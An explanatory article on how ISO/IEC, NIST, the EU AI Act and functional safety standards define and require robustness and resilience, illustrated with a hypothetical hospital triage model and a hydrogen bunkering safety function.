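# Robustness and resilience requirements in AI safety standards

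## What robustness and resilience mean in a safety standard

In AI safety standards, robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when inputs or conditions vary. Resilience is its ability to keep its essential function through a fault or attack, or to recover it soon afterwards. Engineers used both ideas in aviation, process plants and ordinary software long before machine learning, and AI standards have inherited much of the vocabulary from these fields.

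Machine learning makes that vocabulary harder to apply. Developers fit a model to examples and have to measure how it behaves on other inputs, whereas they know, at least in principle, what a rule they wrote themselves does with an unusual input. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-related equipment that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes two ways training can go wrong. The training data may leave out important cases, and further training on common cases can make a model fit rare but real ones less well.

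Two sets of definitions dominate the field. One comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards through a joint committee, and the other from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### A triage model after a software update

An emergency department might use a model to help decide who is seen first. For each adult who arrives, the model takes in age, the complaint that the nurse types, and vital signs such as heart rate, temperature and breathing rate. It returns an urgency score from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). Nurses sometimes don't have time to count breaths, so they leave that field blank. The model can still produce a score from the other fields because its training data contained many blanks.

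The supplier of the hospital's records system installs an overnight update that fills every empty breathing-rate field with 16, a normal figure for an adult. The model hasn't changed, but patients whose breathing nobody counted now appear in the data to be breathing normally. In this department, nurses skip the count most often when a patient is collapsing.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 need a doctor at once. Before the update, the model assesses 920 patients correctly and misses 2 of the 50 emergencies. After the update, it misses 20 emergencies and nothing else changes, so it assesses 902 patients correctly. Accuracy falls from 92.0% to 90.2%, a drop that chance alone could produce between one month's patients and the next, but missed emergencies increase tenfold.

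ISO/IEC's vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723, 2022) defines accuracy as how close a result is to the true value or to the value that people accept as true. In triage, the accepted value might be the score an experienced nurse gives on review. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, adds that an accuracy figure should always come with a test set that represents the expected conditions of use. The 92% figure may have come with an excellent test set, but it described records with blanks in them, which the hospital no longer produces.

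NIST's definition of reliability, taken from TS 5723, adds a time element. A reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. The model's developer could argue with some justification that the product is still reliable, because the given conditions never included a silent change to a field.

Robustness concerns how a system behaves when those conditions change. The update is a perturbation, meaning a defined change to an input or condition, such as noise, fog or a typing error. The developer could have tested it in advance by replacing the blanks in old records with 16. The update also causes a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, because the share of records showing exactly 16 breaths a minute rises sharply overnight.

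By contrast, the department can be resilient even if the model is fragile. Triage continues throughout if staff notice the failure within the hour, switch off the scores, sort patients by a paper protocol and restore the model by evening.

TS 5723 treats security as resistance to deliberate, unauthorised acts that aim to harm a system. If an intruder had planted the 16s, the data and the clinical danger would be the same, but the hospital would need different defences. NIST includes resilience in security, along with measures to avoid, protect against and respond to attacks.

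### How the ISO/IEC and NIST definitions differ

ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), is the reference vocabulary for AI. NIST (2023) also maintains a glossary that collects definitions from many bodies, including ISO/IEC, which makes them easy to compare.

| Term | ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions |
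| Robustness | "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" | The same ability "under a variety of circumstances", with the further aim of limiting harm to people in an unexpected setting |
| Resilience | "ability of a system to recover operational condition quickly following an incident" | Withstanding unexpected events or changes, or keeping functions and structure and degrading "safely and gracefully" where necessary |

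In a definition of robustness, the difference between "any" circumstances and "a variety of" circumstances matters because no test can cover every circumstance. Read literally, the ISO/IEC wording, which uses "any", describes a property that nobody could demonstrate. The committee's own follow-up work treats it as a general goal and requires organisations to specify in writing which circumstances they mean.

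The clause about harm matters more. Suppose the triage model could spot a suspicious record and return "no score, ask a nurse". It would score fewer patients, which counts as a loss of performance under the ISO/IEC definition alone, but it would be doing what NIST wants from a system in an unexpected setting.

The term "performance" is itself ambiguous. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as a "measurable result", which could be almost anything, and software engineers usually use it to mean speed. As arc42, a reference site on software quality, points out, the AI quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 therefore uses the phrase "functional correctness" for what must be maintained. An older definition of robustness, which SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* quotes from a 2010 software vocabulary, is about whether a system functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. That definition would miss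 the triage case, because sixteen breaths a minute is a valid input even though it is false.

The two bodies differ more on resilience. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as recovering quickly. NIST mainly means continuing to function or degrading gracefully, although the same passage also describes resilience as a return to normal function. A hospital that loses its scores for ten minutes and then restores them fits the ISO/IEC definition. One that runs for a week on a cruder but safe scoring rule fits NIST's main definition, but could hardly claim to have recovered quickly.

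A definition from systems engineering covers both hospitals. In a draft on the resilience of systems in general, ISO/IEC (2024) defined resilience as the "ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity", and noted that the capability required under adversity can differ from the normal one. The finished standard, ISO/IEC 9837, appeared as ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026). The useful idea is that a system's essential function is smaller than its full one. For example, a triage desk must put the sickest patients first, but it can work without a five-point scale for a day.

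None of this wording is final. ISO/IEC's catalogue lists two amendments to ISO/IEC 22989 in development. NIST is also revising its framework, though the changes that NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) attributes to the White House's 2025 action plan concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, not robustness. Methods for measuring resilience are at an even earlier stage. The ISO/IEC 24029 series already covers how to test the robustness of neural networks, while the project page for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Resilience Assessment of AI Systems* (2025) shows a ballot on whether to begin work, which opened on 19 November 2025.

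### Inside and outside the domain of use

A system's domain of use is the described range of inputs and conditions for which it is designed. For vehicles, engineers call this the operational design domain. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-3, draft, 2025), the newest part of the robustness series, distinguishes robustness inside the domain of use from robustness outside it.

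In-domain robustness covers special conditions that can occur within the intended domain, including rare events and outliers. The draft's example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany, which should cope with a cheap microphone, background voices, or English technical terms that have become part of German. Out-of-domain robustness covers inputs from outside the intended domain, such as Austrian German. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers gives users some idea of how it will perform in Austria, though it does not make Austria part of the intended domain.

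Data can also count as out-of-domain when every input is familiar and only the mix has changed. If the intended domain has equal numbers of men and women but the speakers in practice are 80% male, observed performance may differ, and the draft treats that as a robustness concern. The triage update is partly a change of this kind. A breathing rate of 16 was always possible, but how often it occurs and what it means have both changed.

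The draft first places differently distributed data outside the domain, but then describes robustness to distribution shift in the clause on in-domain assessment. A developer could therefore file the triage update under either heading. The choice would probably depend on how the hospital and the developer described the domain. The false 16s fall within "breathing rate between 4 and 60" but not within "breathing rate as counted by a nurse, otherwise blank".

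Because robustness depends on how it is described, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), writing about the EU's AI Act, argue that it is not a fixed property of a system. The claim that a model is robust is incomplete without the changes it is robust to, the measure of performance, and the domain.

### From fault to failure

Engineers who study dependable computing describe a breakdown as a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is a cause, such as a defect or a bad input. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces inside the system. A failure occurs when the system delivers a wrong result to whoever relies on it. Not every fault leads to a failure. The default value of 16 has no effect until a nurse skips a count, and even then the other vital signs may be bad enough to produce the right score.

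In the hospital, the new default is the fault, the record with a false breathing rate is the error, and a score of 4 for a patient who needed a 1 is the failure. The model's failure is in turn a fault in the department as a whole. It puts the queue in the wrong order, which is an error, and the department fails when a patient with sepsis waits for two hours. A serious decision error is a wrong output that can cause significant harm if someone acts on it. Despite its name, it is a failure of the model.

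Safety measures act at different points along it:

- Prevention works before or at the fault. The hospital's contract can oblige the records supplier to announce changes to data fields, and the developer can train the model on records with corrupted fields.
- Detection looks for errors before they do damage. A simple counter would show that the share of records with a rate of exactly 16 had jumped overnight.
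- Containment stops an error or a failure from travelling further. The software can send doubtful records to a nurse, or the department can rule that nobody with chest pain scores below 2 in urgency, whatever the model returns.
- Recovery comes after the failure. Staff restore the blank fields, and they also rescore everyone who has arrived since the update, which is easy to forget.

Robustness in the narrow sense means that the output stays good when a disturbance arrives. Resilience depends more on the later stages of containment and recovery. The boundary between them is not sharp, because ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 accepts that organisations can achieve robustness through organisational measures as well as technical ones. If a system detects a perturbation and hands over to an operator, the detector is the part to test.

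### Which documents bind, and which words

How much weight any of these definitions carries depends on the document that contains it.

| Kind of document | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Binding | The EU's AI Act, whose Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Harmonised standard | Voluntary; following it creates a presumption of compliance with the law | European standards for the AI Act |
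| International standard | Voluntary, unless a law or contract makes it binding | ISO/IEC 22989 |
| Technical specification | As above, usually for a subject not yet ripe for a full standard | ISO/IEC TS 5723 |
| Technical report | Informs and sets no requirements | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
| Voluntary framework | Guidance | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. It creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The AI Act relies heavily on this arrangement. Tamponi and colleagues observe that the Act underspecifies robustness and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard, but adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity.

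In a document's number, TS marks a technical specification, TR a technical report and DIS a draft international standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the first part of the robustness series, is a TR that gives background on existing test methods, so a supplier's claim to "comply" with it means very little. A document's label can also change when a country adopts it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted TR 5469 unaltered as an Indian Standard and, in a note, instructed readers to replace "International Standard" with "Indian Standard" throughout. TR 5469 deals with functional safety, the field in which safety integrity levels set how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously.

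In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An organisation that does not meet a requirement cannot claim conformity. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, which according to its cover is not yet a standard and can change without notice, uses both "should" and "shall" in its clause on deployment. An organisation that moves a neural network to a different technology stack "should" use statistical methods to assess the effect on robustness, so it can use another method. Whichever method it uses, the assessment "shall" take any change of arithmetic into account.

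A "shall" requirement can still be weaker than it appears. The draft requires organisations to set a threshold for the acceptable drop in performance before they test, and to justify it, but does not specify the number. Suppose the triage developer had set a limit of 2 percentage points on any fall in accuracy. The update lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, so under the draft's rule the model "shall be considered robust" even though it misses 20 of 50 emergencies.

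The draft offers a way to catch this. An organisation "may" break its assessment into regions, and it "shall" evaluate each part of the domain against the threshold for that part. If the developer treats the 50 urgent patients as a separate region, accuracy there falls from 96% to 60%, and the model fails the test. But the developer has to choose to do this, because the draft permits the breakdown without requiring it.

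## What the EU AI Act and general AI standards require

The triage example showed that a developer who sets the threshold can pass a robustness test with a model that misses 20 of 50 emergencies. In the EU, that developer must also satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act, which sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems only. Some systems are high-risk because they are products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage.

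### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15*, a page of its help desk for the Act, reproduces the five paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Mandatory | Optional or left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with consistent performance throughout the lifecycle | Which level is appropriate |
| 2 | The Commission encourages benchmarks and measurement methods | Providers have no duty here |
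| 3 | The instructions for use declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics | Which metrics |
| 4 | The system is "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies; technical and organisational measures; control of feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans |
| 5 | The system resists unauthorised attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance | Specific measures against each kind of attack, which apply "where appropriate" |

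Paragraph 1 requires the system to keep performing consistently after delivery, so it covers the overnight software update more easily than a single test before sale would. Consistency alone is a weak requirement, because a model that misses the same share of emergencies every month meets it. The minimum level of performance therefore depends on the word "appropriate", for which the Act gives no figure.

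Under paragraph 3, the developer would have to state the 92% accuracy figure and the metric behind it in the instructions. Paragraph 3 doesn't cover robustness, but Article 13, on transparency, partly makes up for this by requiring the instructions to cover the robustness that the provider tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The provider still picks the metric, so it can report that the model is "92% correct" even though a hospital would learn more from "2 of 50 emergencies missed".

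Paragraph 4 closely fits the triage failure because it covers faults in the system's environment as well as inside it, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The developer must therefore take measures against such faults. Redundancy is only one permitted way to do this, so a supplier without a backup model doesn't breach the article for that reason alone.

The rule on feedback loops applies to systems that continue to learn after sale. If the triage model retrained itself every night on the department's records, a patient it wrongly scored 4 would wait longer, receive fewer checks and perhaps be recorded as a mild case. The model would then learn to score similar patients 4. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must deal with any loops that remain.

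Paragraph 5 would apply if an intruder had planted the false breathing rates. It requires providers, where appropriate, to have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning (tampering with training data), model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a mistake), confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

The Commission's page also has a plain-language summary, marked as not legally binding. It states that systems "should" be resilient to errors and providers "should" ensure cybersecurity, but both are obligations in the article itself.

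### Where the wording is unclear

The Act's text confirms Tamponi and colleagues' complaint that it underspecifies robustness. Paragraph 4 first requires resilience, then describes how providers may achieve "robustness", as if the words were interchangeable. The difference matters for a system that withholds a doubtful score and calls a nurse, because it fails safely without being robust in the narrow sense. The mention of fail-safe plans suggests that the article allows this behaviour, but the article doesn't specify how often a system may resort to it.

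"As resilient as possible" is also hard to reconcile with "appropriate". On its own, the phrase could require every measure that technology allows, whatever the cost, but read with paragraph 1 it more plausibly means as resilient as is reasonable for the risk. Paragraph 5 omits "as possible" and simply requires resilience against attack. This appears stricter, but the next sentence requires technical solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

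The article does not clearly address distribution shift. If a heatwave fills the department with older patients, the patient population changes, but the records contain no errors, faults or inconsistencies, so only the general duty of consistent performance seems to apply. The feedback rule has a similar gap. It clearly covers a model that retrains itself overnight, but it may not cover a developer who collects a year of records, retrains the model offline and ships a new version, even though the same bias can enter the data.

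Responsibility is also uncertain. Paragraph 4 requires organisational measures but does not specify who must take them. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for the system's compliance, but the hospital has the paper protocol and the staff who know how to use it. Whether paragraph 4 or 5 applies depends on intent, which may stay unknown for weeks after the data went wrong. An employee with a valid login who enters false symptoms to move a friend up the queue is probably not an "unauthorised third party".

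### How a standard would turn the duty into a test

Harmonised standards are supposed to resolve much of this. The Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies handling AI. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Each draft goes to a public enquiry and then to a vote of the national standards bodies. The Commission assesses the finished text before deciding whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

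The European Commission described its criteria for assessing standards in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests must be reproducible and able to demonstrate compliance objectively. Its requirements must concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

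For robustness, that is a lot to ask. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's in-house science service, concedes that a standard may be unable to list every technique or prescribe one measurement for every system. Its authors expect something more general:

- criteria and priorities for choosing robustness measures
- the technical conditions and environments in which providers measure, monitor and report robustness
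- help with defining metrics that suit the system's intended use and risks, together with effective test protocols

A standard like this might require the triage developer to count missed emergencies, because they are the main danger to patients. It might also require further measurements after delivery, and tests with altered default values because hospitals update their software. It would probably not state how many misses are acceptable. The brief also notes that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. The European standard can use test techniques for neural networks from the ISO/IEC 24029 series, but it still needs its own requirements.

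Getting the level of detail right has been difficult. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards against the criteria above. The European Commission reported that the main problems included how detailed the technical requirements were, the scope and structure of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

### Missed deadlines and new dates

The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. A revised request in June 2025 extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Joint Research Centre attributed the early delays to the difficulty of agreeing on new projects and their scope. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development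 of Standards* (2025) announced that the two organisations' technical boards had adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the work.

One of the requested standards, EN 18286, has been published. It covers the quality management system that a provider needs under the Act. Parliament's researchers date its publication to October 2026, although Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, already listed it as published in July. The rest were still in development in October. The presumption of conformity depends on citation in the Official Journal, which is a separate step from publication by CEN and CENELEC.

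The EU responded by postponing the law. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026 and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the Official Journal records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation's recitals cite the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change.

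Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which is 16 months and a year later than planned, respectively. A triage model that also counts as a medical device could fall under both annexes, so its developer would be safer planning for the earlier date.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under the recitals, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, provided that the design stays the same. The triage developer could therefore sell an unchanged model for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives developers a reason to leave a model's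 design unchanged, but the triage failure came from a change in the software around the model.

The regulation also affects which systems count as high-risk. According to its recitals, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation do not fulfil a safety function. Whether Article 15 applies therefore depends partly on the provider's stated purpose for the system. Machinery is leaving the scheme, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

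### A separate standard for robustness

JTC 21 originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of EN 18229, a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. Part 1 was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and a draft from May 2026 still cites it under that title. By July, the Luxembourg data sheet listed separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, and none for robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry in the German standards body's register, only partly reflects this change. It keeps the title "Accuracy and robustness" for Part 2, but its abstract describes a document about transparency.

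Robustness has since become a separate project. DIN lists it as Part 5, prEN 18229-5, with a start date of 4 August 2026. In late August, the entry listed a responsible working group but no draft. Parliament's researchers counted the project among those still in development in October. The gap in the numbering suggests a Part 4 on accuracy.

The committee may be able to reuse text from the earlier combined draft, but the formal project began more than three years after the Commission's first request and 16 months before the first application date. In those 16 months, the draft has to go through the public enquiry, the vote, the Commission's assessment and citation. If it doesn't, providers will have to interpret "as resilient as possible" themselves.

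Under Article 41 of the Act, the European Commission can write its own "common specifications" as a substitute for the standards, and these also give a presumption of conformity. In its February reply, the Commission said it was not planning any, though it could issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### What the drafts on risk and cybersecurity add

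Two neighbouring standards are further along. CEN and CENELEC sent both drafts out for enquiry in May 2026, and both can still change.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, sets out a process that covers a system's whole life. The provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, reduces them, tests the result and continues to collect information after sale. The provider must also set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify acceptable levels. For example, the developer of a triage model would have to justify a tolerance for missed emergencies and show that the model meets it, though two developers could still choose different tolerances.

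prEN 18228 defines "performance" as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose. This is the Act's own definition, and it is more demanding than ISO/IEC's "measurable result". The purpose of a triage model is to get the sickest patients seen first, so under this definition a tenfold rise in missed emergencies is hard to dismiss as a 1.8-point loss of accuracy. prEN 18228 also defines foreseeable misuse to include use that results from interaction with other systems, including AI systems, so a provider cannot limit the analysis to what users might do wrong.

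CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity and supports paragraph 5 of Article 15. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five threats in that paragraph. The draft uses "control" to mean limiting or containing the consequences of an attack, which helps the system continue operating within acceptable risk levels. Much of what this field calls resilience therefore appears under cybersecurity.

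The draft has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about what an attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. It also defines prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in the text that a model reads. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in the technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that no provider can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. This is a sensible reading of paragraph 5, which, taken literally, requires systems to be resilient without qualification.

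Neither draft replaces the missing robustness standard, because the first sets out a general process for identifying and controlling risks and the second deals with attackers. Testing a triage model against a non-malicious change to a default value falls mainly under Part 5.

### How the general frameworks compare

Organisations that can't wait for the European standards often turn to more general documents.

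| Document | What it addresses | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Risks of AI systems, for any organisation that wants to use it | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | None for Article 17, on quality management |
| ISO/IEC TS 25864 (planned) | How to assess the resilience of an AI system | None |
| EU code of practice | General-purpose AI models | A way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption of conformity |

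NIST's framework sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It sets no pass mark, but it is more specific than the Act about safe failure. Its outcomes include a system that can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge, while Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans only as an option. An organisation that took the framework seriously would have asked how the triage model handles unreliable records.

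ISO/IEC 42001 specifies a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Auditors can certify organisations against it, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. A certified company can still sell a fragile model, because the certificate applies to the organisation rather than to its models.

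The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for satisfying the Act's rules on quality management, because the standard and the Act differ in how they understand risk and in their overall objectives. According to the Joint Research Centre, existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. To a company, 20 missed emergencies are partly a matter of liability and reputation, and insurance can reduce that risk without helping the patients. The Joint Research Centre still found some relevant clauses that European standards could borrow.

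ISO/IEC TS 25864 is the only document in the table devoted to resilience. ISO/IEC plans for it to provide a framework of guidelines, methods and quantifiable metrics for assessing resilience. Such metrics would be useful because Article 15 provides no way to compare a system that recovers in ten minutes with one that runs for a week in a reduced mode.

The code of practice covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The European Parliament notes that the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool for compliance, although only harmonised standards bring the presumption of conformity. According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, the code has limited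 legal effect.

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such. If the triage developer built the product on someone else's language model, the developer would be responsible for the robustness of the whole system, while the model's supplier would follow the code. The Joint Research Centre expects the harmonised standards to work for such systems, but that will be hard if the developer cannot inspect or freeze the underlying model.

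### Who writes the standards

Because the Act leaves so much open, the members of JTC 21 decide important questions, such as whether a provider must report robustness separately for the most urgent patients or may report an average. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the committee's work and that the public could not see the minutes or find out who employed the experts.

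The complaint rests partly on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The group concluded that the drafting of standards should be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to disclose their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

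The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had already defended the process in January 2025, describing transparency as a key principle of standard-setting. The Commission's February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman went much further, arguing that the standards bodies are private organisations responsible for the technical content. The Commission supervises them through its request, seven officials registered as observers on the committee, and its final assessment. It argued that the 2024 ruling doesn't extend to drafts, because they have no legal effect before citation, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also argued that the expert-group rules on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI, and with them much of the expertise.

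To describe the balance of interests among the experts, the European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half. This evidence is too weak for an outsider to confirm or refute the charge that industry dominates. The results are on a platform that requires a login, the Commission holds no official statistics of its own, and the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. Industry could also be the largest single group even if the other four groups together form a majority, and "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients.

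Some facts suggest that industry does not fully control the standards process. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A trade union representative chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work. The Commission acknowledged that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

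In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC said that their rules keep working documents within the bodies that cooperate on a standard, but that anyone can comment on a finished draft through the national members during the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, with a dedicated website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. None of this shows who proposed or opposed a particular requirement before the enquiry.

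The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness.

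The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records her decision of 25 November 2026, which found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

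The think tank OpenForum Europe welcomed a Commission proposal to replace the regulation that governs European standard-setting (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

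## How functional safety standards treat AI components

The European robustness standard is still unwritten, but older functional safety standards already set numerical limits on failure. Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. The central standard, IEC 61508, limits how often these systems may fail dangerously. IEC (2010) issued the current edition as a basic safety publication, so committees that write standards for particular industries build on it.

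IEC 61508 is written for hardware and conventional software. According to TR 5469, the technical report on AI that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished, mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and some forbid it.

### From a hazard to an integrity level

Hydrogen-powered ships refuel in port, a process called bunkering. Hydrogen has no colour or smell, ignites easily and burns at any concentration between 4% and 75% in air. A leak is most dangerous in an enclosed space, such as the one where the fuel line meets the ship's tank. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system designed to help operators respond to such a leak. The conventional protection around this system illustrates how IEC 61508 works.

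Engineers first identify the hazards, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risk is too high, they reduce it in a set order. They start with the design, for example by putting a ship's bunkering station on an open deck where gas can disperse. Then they add protective devices, which is the step where functional safety belongs, and finally they give users information and warnings.

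For the leak, the engineers specify a safety function that closes the valves and stops the pumps when a sensor reads 4% hydrogen. They then assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) according to how much risk it has to remove. A dangerous failure would be leaving the valves open during a leak. An unnecessary shutdown costs money but leaves the ship safe.

The limits depend on whether a function operates continuously or only in a rare emergency. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces both sets.

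| Level | Continuous or frequent use: dangerous failures per hour | Rare use: failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

A SIL 2 shutdown system that acts only in emergencies must fail less than once in every 100 times it is needed. A SIL 2 function that runs continuously must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours.

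Finally, engineers must show that the function meets its level, and the method depends on the type of failure. Random failures come from physical causes, such as a valve that sticks through wear, and engineers can estimate their frequency from component records. Systematic failures come from mistakes in design or procedure, such as a programmer typing 14% instead of 4%. Every copy of the program then fails in the same way until someone corrects the mistake. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) summarises the procedure as calculating a failure probability for random faults and following prescribed methods to avoid systematic ones.

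A trained model's mistakes are systematic. If a frozen model misreads a certain pattern of sensor values, it will normally misread that pattern every time and in every copy. The methods that functional safety standards prescribe for systematic mistakes check a program against a detailed specification. A trained model usually lacks one, so its developers depend much more on testing.

### How long a test would have to run

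Suppose a component works continuously and its dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without one is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million hours, the test must be long enough that a component failing at exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

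That is about 3,400 years on one unit, or 3.4 years on a thousand units running in parallel. If the component fails once during the test, the required test time rises to about 47 million hours.

A non-binding annex to IEC 61508 gives the same 30 million hours for SIL 2, and 3 billion hours for SIL 4. The SIL 2 figure is for the strict end of the band. Getting just inside the band, below one failure in a million hours, takes a tenth of the time, which is still 340 years.

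Functions that act only on demand need much less testing than those that run continuously. If a shutdown system handles about 3,000 demands without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and they can run that many tests by simulating leaks.

In 1993, two papers argued that testing alone could not establish the very low failure rates that some industries demanded, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an engineer with no prior opinion about a system's reliability. After t₀ hours without failure, the engineer should put the chance that the system will run another t hours without failure at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. An even chance of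 a billion more hours without failure would require a billion failure-free hours of testing first.

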